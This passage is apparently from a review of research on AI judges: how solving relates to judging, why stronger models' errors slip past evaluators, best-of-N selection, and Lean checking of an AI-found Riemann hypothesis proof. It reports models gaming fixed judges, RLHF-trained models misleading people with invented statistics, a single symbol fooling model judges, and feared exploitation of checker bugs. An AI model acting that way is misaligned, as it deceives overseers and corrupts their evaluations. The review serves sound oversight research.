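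The scoring is also doubtful. GPT-5 supposedly solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 66% of the MATH problems in *S2J*. The two samples differ, but the automatic marking probably rejected many correct answers and so counted some solved problems as unsolved.

The judging scores may also be too low. One solution claimed that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 identified this mistake but got no credit, because it placed the mistake in step 3 and the human label was step 2. The benchmark numbers steps from zero, so a judge that counts from one would be off by one every time.

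GPT-4 also correctly judged solutions to some questions it had failed to solve. For example, it failed to work out how many hours somebody spends on meditation and yoga in four weeks, yet it correctly accepted a solution that arrived at 34. Such cases are weak evidence of skill at judging, because a judge that accepts nearly everything will often be right about correct solutions to problems it can't solve.

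### "Weakly correlated" and "strongly associated"

*Do Before You Judge* calls the two abilities weakly correlated, while Zhang and colleagues call them strongly associated. Much of this disagreement disappears when the results are on the same scale. The percentages from Zhang and colleagues correspond to these ordinary correlations between solving a problem and judging it correctly:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
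|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Lin and colleagues would call the GSM8K correlations weak and the MATH correlations moderate. These correlations do not yet account for whether the solution contained an error. The same calculation for the three *S2J* judges in the table above gives correlations from about −0.02 to 0.32.

A correlation can also be low when the effect is large. GPT-5 failed only about ten of the 400 GSM8K problems, but its verdicts were wrong half the time, so whether it solved a problem could explain very little of the variation in its verdicts. With those two success rates, the highest possible correlation is about 0.16, and GPT-5's was 0.11. Zhang and colleagues are right that judging was much worse on GSM8K problems the judge failed to solve, but knowing which problems GPT-5 solved does little to predict which ones it judged correctly. The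 limit on the correlation matters much less on MMLU-Pro, where judges failed more questions.

A stronger model usually solves more questions and judges answers better, so solving and judging scores rise together across models. This can happen even if each model's judging errors are on questions it can solve, so comparing models can give a different impression from comparing questions. A developer choosing a judge can therefore use solving scores as a rough guide, but can't assume that the judge will be reliable on every question it can solve.

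The judging task also affects the results. A judge can be lenient when marking a single answer but not when choosing between two, and finding the first error requires more than knowing the right final answer. The studies also used answers from different performers, and some performers' mistakes are harder to spot than others'.

### Giving the judge an answer to compare with

If a judge can solve a question but doesn't use that ability when judging, the developer can give it a solution. When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were above 0.5.

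This increase is partly automatic. A judge that compares each answer with its own will be right whenever its own answer is right. When its own answer is wrong, it will reject every right answer and accept any answer that repeats its mistake. Its accuracy at judging will therefore closely follow its accuracy at solving, whether or not it judges better overall. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that could solve more than half of the questions. Lin and colleagues also warn that a wrong reference can lead a judge to reject correct work.

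A correct reference answer helps much more. When Sun and colleagues supplied the true answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on pairs of MATH answers rose from 67% to 94%. Without it, the model had correctly judged only 66% of the pairs for problems it could solve, so it had not been using its own solutions well. Averaged over the three question sets, the 12 models scored between 83% and 97% with the true answer. The smaller ones still made many mistakes on GPQA, where Qwen2.5-7B misjudged a quarter of the pairs even when given the true answer.

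A correct reference answer therefore makes the questions easier to judge but no easier to solve, and someone has to supply it.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

The studies above tested models that had already finished training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked both abilities while models were learning new facts. They used invented facts so that they would know exactly how often a model had seen each one.

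The researchers fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these 150 facts, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to produce each fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge proposed answers. They asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model inclined to say yes would not look like a good judge. The training data contained no such questions.

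All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge answers well above chance while producing almost none of the correct ones itself. The gap usually closed with more training, but it remained for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

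Davidson and colleagues suggest that recognition is easier because the model only has to choose between two words, whereas to produce an unfamiliar name it has to get every part right. Some of the false pairings may also have been easy to reject. For example, the researchers asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, and a model that knows about malaria could say no without having learned the new fact.

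The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to produce the invented facts, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Larger models retained more, as did models that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

Finally, the researchers trained the models on sentences in which new answers replaced the original ones. The models then produced the new answers instead of the old ones, but when asked to judge, they accepted both. None of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong, so the models had learned an additional answer without learning to reject the first. Here the models performed better than they judged, although they had earlier learned to judge before they could perform.

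### Tests on leading models

Davidson and colleagues could not control what companies had trained their models on, so they used facts that get different amounts of press coverage. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Share prices get the most coverage and lottery numbers the least, and recent events generally get more than old ones. The wrong answers were close to the right ones, such as an index value off by up to 2%.

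The models could neither produce nor recognise the most obscure facts. They could recognise facts with more coverage but often failed to produce them, and they could do both for facts with the most coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of 84%.

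Guessing explains part of this difference. A model that knew half of the scores perfectly and tossed a coin over the rest would produce 50% of them and judge with 75% accuracy. GPT 5.4's 84% is better than that, so it really did recognise some scores that it couldn't produce. But averaged over all three kinds of fact, this advantage almost vanishes:

| Model | Facts produced | Balanced accuracy in judging | Expected if it knows or guesses |
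|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The last column is halfway between the share of facts produced and 100%. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap between judging and producing, in raw percentages, is wider in smaller models. On these figures, guessing accounts for nearly all of the widening, because a model that produces fewer facts has more chances to gain from guessing. Judging may still have a real advantage over producing on moderately covered facts, such as the basketball scores, that is cancelled out in the averages by worse judging of other facts.

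More reasoning didn't help the models produce more facts. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept answers, both right and wrong: it accepted 90% of right answers, up from 82%, and rejected 61% of wrong ones, down from 64%.

The researchers also used the weekly Billboard music chart to look for outdated facts. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This resembles the behavior of the models that accepted both old and new answers. But Gemini 3 Flash confused a week with the following one about as often as with the previous one, which suggests that it mixed up nearby dates rather than relying on outdated information.

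### The generative AI paradox

Some earlier research had pointed the other way. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models can learn to produce expert-looking work without understanding it to the same degree. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, but when asked about the story, it said they had sketched only one design.

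The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. In one version the model wrote a response, and in the other it chose the best response from a list. On ten of the sets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing. Both models did so on seven sets.

The "paradox" compares models with people. It holds if a model chooses worse than a person who writes equally well, even if the model does better at choosing than at writing. In the image tests, the models did score higher at choosing than at generating, but they still chose less accurately than people. Scoring also differed between the two versions, because raters could accept any suitable written response, while only one option on the list counted as correct. The results are therefore compatible with those of Davidson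 and colleagues, who also studied a narrower ability, recalling single facts.

GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the alternatives were obviously irrelevant, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, although the articles were no harder to summarise. People remained accurate with both kinds of alternatives.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, applied the idea to judges. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 answered 905 trivia questions and then marked other models' answers. On questions they had answered correctly, they were right about 80% to 90% of the answers, when a judge that used what it knew should have been right about nearly all of them. Separating right answers from wrong ones makes the result look worse. Their counts for these questions imply the following rates:

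| Judge | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 16% |

PaLM-2 accepted five out of six wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. It also accepted 89% of right answers to questions it had got wrong, nearly the same share as for questions it had got right. Oh and colleagues suspect a bias towards agreeing. These models are old, but the judges that Lin and colleagues tested in 2025 were also too lenient.

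### Why people may differ

The evidence supports a limited link between how well a model solves questions and how well it judges answers to them. Stronger solvers are usually better judges, and a model often judges worse on questions it fails. But a model that solves a question can still misjudge answers to it. Models can also recognise some facts before they can produce them.

Solving and judging may be more closely linked in people. A person who has just worked out that the answer is 10 will remember it when she marks an answer of 4. In these experiments, the models solved and judged in separate sessions, so the judge had to start again unless the researchers supplied the earlier answer. A person can also decline to judge a question she doesn't understand. The models that Oh and colleagues tested had "I don't know" as an option but seldom used it, even on questions they couldn't answer.

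West and colleagues found that performance in writing responses and in choosing among them was more closely linked in people than in GPT-4. But they compared averages across tasks, and different people did the writing and the choosing, so their data can't show whether an individual judges best on the questions she can solve.

Like the models, people may find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it. Davidson and colleagues point to long-standing psychological research on the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. A supervisor may recognise a correct fact she couldn't have recalled. Recognition is less likely to help her with a long argument in an unfamiliar field, where she has no stored answer to recognise.

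Oh and colleagues note that people usually assume a human evaluator can do the task she is evaluating. Supervisors of advanced AI will increasingly lack that ability. To find out how much this matters, experimenters would need to have the same people solve and mark the same questions, and measure separately how often they accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones.

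## Judging gets harder as the performer gets better

How hard an answer is to judge depends on who wrote it as well as on whether the judge can solve the question. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's work, and measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average solve rate.

The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that mostly test reasoning about short texts. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For each problem, the judges marked eight of each performer's 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible. They had no answer key, and they wrote out their reasoning before calling each answer correct or incorrect.

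### Right answers to hard problems

The researchers divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. As the problems got harder, judges rejected a steadily larger share of the right answers, but their success at rejecting wrong answers followed no clear pattern.

Zhou and colleagues think this happens because judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two matching balls among his six, so the probability is 1/3. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed that two of the six outcomes were favourable, but then decided the answer was 1/5 and rejected the solution. Another model read the judges'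 reasoning and found mistakes of this kind behind 39.1% of the wrongly rejected answers to hard problems.

When such a judge's own answers are wrong, it can do worse than chance, especially if there are few options. With three options, it rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, two wrong answers seldom match, so it would score about 44%. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on hard reasoning questions, some of which have only three options, but not on the knowledge questions, which have ten.

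The two judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict accepted more right answers as problems got easier, as the other judges did, but they also rejected more wrong ones. The lack of a pattern for wrong answers may therefore apply only to judges that reason briefly.

### Stronger performers make less visible mistakes

The performer's ability affected judgments of wrong answers most. As a judge of maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed a similar decline on all three kinds of question. They accepted a high share of right answers from weaker performers and only a slightly higher share from stronger ones.

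This comparison used only problems that every performer had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' mistakes did not come only from harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to see. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently, which produces a tidy solution with a wrong answer.

Similarity between performer and judge may also exaggerate the decline. In experiments with 12 models, Lu and colleagues found that the more the judge's solutions resembled the performer's, the more of the performer's wrong answers the judge accepted. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may make some of the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key may exaggerate the decline too. If the key is wrong, a strong performer's correct answer counts as an error, and so does the judge's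 decision to accept it.

The pattern also appears with newer models and harder mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded individual steps in solutions to frontier problems. All three spotted errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the stronger models. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 called most steps correct and couldn't identify the stronger models' errors.

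### When a better solver is a better judge

A supervisor might hope to keep up with a stronger performer by using a stronger judge. Averaged over all problems, the models that solved more did judge better, but the link changed with the difficulty of the problem:

| Average solve rate | How judging changed as judges got better at solving |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | In maths, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. In the other subjects it hardly changed. |
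| 40–50% (medium) | It rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9. |
| 80–90% (easy) | It rose steadily until judges solved about 90% of the problems, then much faster. |

On hard problems, a stronger judge was little better than a weak one. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters that discard the answers they reject. With strong performers, neither filter helped much, so the two were about equally useful. Filtering raised the share of right answers by at most ten percentage points.

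Weaker performers gained more when GPT-4o filtered their answers. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B led Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points after. This is partly because strong performers have less room to improve, but their mistakes were also harder for GPT-4o to catch.

### Same task, same judge, harder to judge

Judging difficulty thus belongs to a task, a performer and a judge together, and it can rise while the task and the judge stay the same. Suppose a developer replaces a model that gets 50 problems in 100 wrong with one that gets only 20 wrong, and the judge's true negative rate falls from 68% to 17%, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B. The judge lets through 16 of the old model's wrong answers and about 17 of the new one's. The new model makes far fewer mistakes, but just as many get past the judge. (A randomly chosen accepted answer is still more likely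 to be right than before, because the new model gives more right answers.)

The change can also distort test results. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers from either model, J falls from 0.63 to 0.12, and the new model's reported score is 93% when its true accuracy is 80%. A developer who corrects that score with the error rates she measured on the old model will conclude that the new one is right 96% of the time. She has to measure the judge's error rates again for each new performer, using new answers already known to be right or wrong.

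The difficulty of judging also depends on the judge. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers accepted as correct more of their own mistakes and those of models from their own family, but slightly fewer of those made by other families. Models therefore gained least from judging their own work.

Lu and colleagues suggest that some models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed the mistakes it can recognise, it will find few of the remaining ones when it checks again.

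### Choosing the best of many answers

A judge's mistakes matter more when somebody uses its scores to choose among many answers. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out a simple case. A performer writes N answers, and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Put the true quality and the judge's score on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then each answer's quality is

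quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise has an average of 0 and is independent of the score. Choosing the highest score does nothing to the noise, which still averages 0 for the chosen answer. So

expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ × (expected maximum of N standard normals)

A standard normal is a random number from the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 100 such numbers is about 2.51 on average. If ρ is 0.5, the chosen answer is therefore 0.5 × 2.51 ≈ 1.25 standard deviations better than the performer's average. A perfect judge would reach 2.51 with the same 100 answers and need only about six to reach 1.25. The performer would have to write about two million answers for the fallible judge to reach 2.51.

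| Answers to choose from | Expected score of the chosen answer | Expected true quality if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

More choice gives a better answer, but the judge also overrates the chosen answer by more.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent attempts by a performer that doesn't change. It also assumes that scores and qualities follow a joint normal distribution, so that a higher score is as good a sign of quality among the highest-scoring answers as among average ones. Answers that are either right or wrong don't fit this assumption, because their quality takes only two values. The correlation must also be measured on the set of answers the judge is choosing from, since a judge may tell good answers from bad across different questions and still rank attempts at one question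 poorly.

### When more choice makes things worse

Reddy and Karmakar found a case in which more choice didn't help, although the formula implies that it always does when ρ is positive. The task was to write a short arithmetic program that gives the right output for eight inputs. Their judge was a simple statistical model that evaluated programs without running them, using their length and the operations they contained, alone and in adjacent pairs.

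A randomly chosen program got about 8% of the outputs right. Choosing from 2,048 programs by running them raised this to 83%. When the simple judge chose, accuracy peaked at about 512 programs and fell to 10% with 2,048, although the judge's score for its choices kept rising. With so many candidates, the highest-scoring program is probably one that happens to have features the judge overrates. In a larger version of the task, accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

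The formula can also be too pessimistic. When some language models judged real code, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results. Yet when they chose among 32 programs, they achieved 74% of what a perfect judge would have, because they ranked the best programs well. Selection depends on how reliable a judge is at the top of its scale, and an overall correlation is a poor measure of that.

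Reddy and Karmakar also prompted a model to write programs that would win undeserved approval, but this did not raise the judge's scores. Simply picking from ordinary programs, not designed to mislead, produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the result of running the code.

### How training changes which errors survive

When a judge only selects answers, the performer stays the same. Training changes the performer, and with it the mistakes that the judge sees. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of obvious mistakes and 10% of hidden ones:

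| Out of 100 answers | Right | Obvious mistakes | Hidden mistakes | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 70% |
| Training removes most obvious mistakes | 87 | 3 | 10 | 28% |
| Training also turns some of them into hidden ones | 77 | 3 | 20 | 20% |

In the second row, the model has improved but hasn't learned to hide mistakes. The judge's true negative rate still falls from 70% to 28%, because most of the mistakes it could catch are gone. The third row is worse, because the number of hidden mistakes has doubled. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers, it also accepts 90% of hidden mistakes, so training doesn't favor right answers over hidden mistakes. Where right answers are hard to produce, the model may learn to make hidden mistakes instead. The selection formula doesn't account for this change because it treats ρ as fixed.

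Whether a flaw stays hidden depends partly on the judge's instructions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that both people and models find a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or a fabrication. Model judges caught 31% of omissions with a general instruction and 79% with a list of error types to look for. They raised false alarms on 20% of sound arguments in both cases. An AI agent that oversells its research by leaving out a failed experiment would be making this kind of omission.

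Training can exploit a judge thoroughly. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed learned judge, the judge's scores rose while the true reward, which they measured by running the model's output, fell by 90%. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained a model against a judge of reasoning steps. Rephrasing the model's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the apparent improvement was in the wording. They also report that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could make model judges accept wrong answers. The average false positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A single symbol would not fool a person, so these experiments don't show whether training also produces mistakes that deceive people.

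### People with three minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote solutions to programming problems from the APPS dataset.

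During training, automatic judges replaced human ones. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on chatbot users' general preferences and the other on people's verdicts about this kind of argument. For programming, they had noticed that people typically write two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

Real people then judged the models from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each question about a passage, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

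| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, although the models' accuracy barely improved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Because the questions were the same, the difference in that row comes from how convincing the wrong answers were. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

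The mistakes that remained after training were different. Before training, the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics that readers found authoritative. The original coding model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the students' tests, and they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

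The judges worked under severe limits. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, and the judges' verdicts were already wrong more than 40% of the time before training, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Wen and colleagues did not test people with more time or different levels of skill.

### Models that couldn't see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found more serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories. Because the performer usually couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, there was almost nothing to reward except a plausible argument. In the programming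 tasks, the program also shortened about a third of the problem descriptions.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers said they deliberately limited the information, since real evaluators don't have all of it either. But a person with three minutes can at least look up a quotation in the passage. The 2024 paper doesn't mention these limits and presents the training as standard practice.

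Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both performer and judge the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again and hid them from the judge, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story explains most of the difference.

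This undermines the claim that ordinary human feedback makes models more convincing without making them more correct, at least for the reading task. It doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers become harder to spot, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make more convincing mistakes than before, as in the second row of the table of obvious and hidden mistakes. The human results from 2024 are still evidence of what can happen when the judge used in training can't tell right from wrong.

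### Evidence from ordinary training

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in models that had gone through normal training. They followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, from one training stage to the next. Three other models judged the answers with and without the performer's reasoning. The researchers measured how well the judges did when they saw the reasoning, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases the judges had got right and wrong without it.

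Accuracy rose by up to 56 percentage points during training, but the reasoning became no more useful to judges, and for wrong answers it sometimes became less useful. On GSM8K, the judges accepted some of Tulu's wrong answers when they couldn't see the reasoning. Once they saw it, they rejected 72% of those answers from the version of Tulu trained on example answers, but only 60% from the version also trained on preferences. Across seven models, the most accurate ones tended to give the least useful reasoning.

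The change is smaller than in the 2024 experiment and comes from a more realistic source, but the comparison is less controlled because Zhu and colleagues didn't restrict it to questions that the model failed at both stages. A better model fails on fewer questions, and those are probably harder, so part of the drop may be due to the questions' difficulty rather than more persuasive writing. The researchers also used only 200 questions from each set, so an accurate model leaves few wrong answers to study.

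Their test with people was also small, with nineteen students judging answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. This difference is too small to show that the reasoning did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Rewriting the reasoning in a clearer style didn't reliably help the model judges either. They did judge maths answers better when given new information, such as where the model's other attempts disagreed.

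### Keeping the judge up to date

Training doesn't have to make mistakes harder to spot. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, their models became more accurate, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. In the OpenAI experiment that Leike described, the judge trained alongside the performer, and people found the solutions easier to check as training went on.

Reddy and Karmakar repeated the training run in which the true reward had collapsed, but this time they ran about a tenth of the model's outputs and kept retraining the judge on the results. The model ended with six times the true reward of the one trained against the fixed judge. Retraining the judge on another model's verdicts, with the same budget, worked less well. The judge therefore needed correct verdicts on the performer's latest answers, and a supervisor can supply those only for work she can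 reliably check.

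## Mathematics and software: what a machine check settles

A program can sometimes check work that hardly anyone could have produced. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

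### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory check one by hand, but the number of steps makes this a job for computers.

In Lean, a statement is a kind of *type*, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean treats a proof *h* that P implies Q as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If somebody applies *h* to a proof of a different statement, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step. Long proofs combine many small steps like this. A relatively small program, the *kernel*, works out what each finished proof proves and compares that with the claimed statement. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

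The proof is therefore a certificate, like a route through a network, but the file that the checkers read takes up about 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another after just over three minutes on 64.

Writing the certificate used to be the main obstacle. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had already proved both results in ordinary prose, so the work was mostly translation, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof to translate.

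### What people checked in November

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four questions to ask before trusting a Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) answered them for the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the day after the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.)

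| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the intended one? | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the statements |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

Only the first answer depends on mathematical judgement. For the others, people have to run programs and choose which programs to trust.

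*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, accepted the roughly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results on which the main theorems depend. Rubinstein also listed the axioms behind the theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. This matters because Lean allows authors to add a statement as an axiom without proof, so someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it.

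Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped write. This would be worrying if Claude had determined whether the proof passed, but the kernels did that, and anyone can rerun them.

The kernels can contain mistakes too. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding software bugs, including bugs in Lean's kernel that could have let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that some people worried an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He had not seen one do so unless somebody told it to. The usual protection is to check a proof with several kernels, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

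A kernel that has itself been proved correct gives stronger protection. Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. de Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program might still have bugs. The official Lean kernel checked the proof of con-leche's correctness, so the two kernels are not completely independent. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be wrong only if several different programs had all missed the mistake.

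### Is it the right statement?

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The Xena guide gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

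That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound checker. A formal statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous. If someone defined the zeta function so that it always equalled 1, it would have no zeros, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of a line or two that all its zeros lie in the right place.

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the short statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A reader must also trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described both the definition and the statement more than a year before the proof, so the performer didn't write the standard the kernel checked the proof against.

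Other theorems are harder to state. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formal conjectures, deliberately leaves out a version that covers a wider family of functions. Mathlib's definition of those functions returns 0 where their series doesn't converge, which creates zeros that the actual functions don't have.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is an extreme case. An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, also written by AI. The Xena guide says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The guide argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Lean accepted the proof. A wrong definition could easily drop a group from the list, which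 would make the theorem false. This reasoning doesn't cover mistakes that make the theorem weaker, such as an extra entry on the list.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the advertised result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena guide counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that it had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed that it did.

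### Whether anyone understands the proof

A correct proof can leave people without an explanation of why the theorem is true. Rubinstein used three AI models to help write a guide to the new proof in the style of classical number theory. The second draft, dated two days after the announcement, is 265 pages long and covers only the original Riemann hypothesis. It still depends on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove outright. The kernel had settled whether the theorem was true before anyone had written out the full argument for human readers.

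On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed the same kinds of checks as the 17-million-line version, so the kernels' results don't distinguish the two, although people who want to study the argument would presumably prefer the shorter one.

Two months earlier, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can solve major open problems but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. If AI produces solutions faster than people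 can digest them, a solved problem is no longer good evidence that anyone's understanding has grown.

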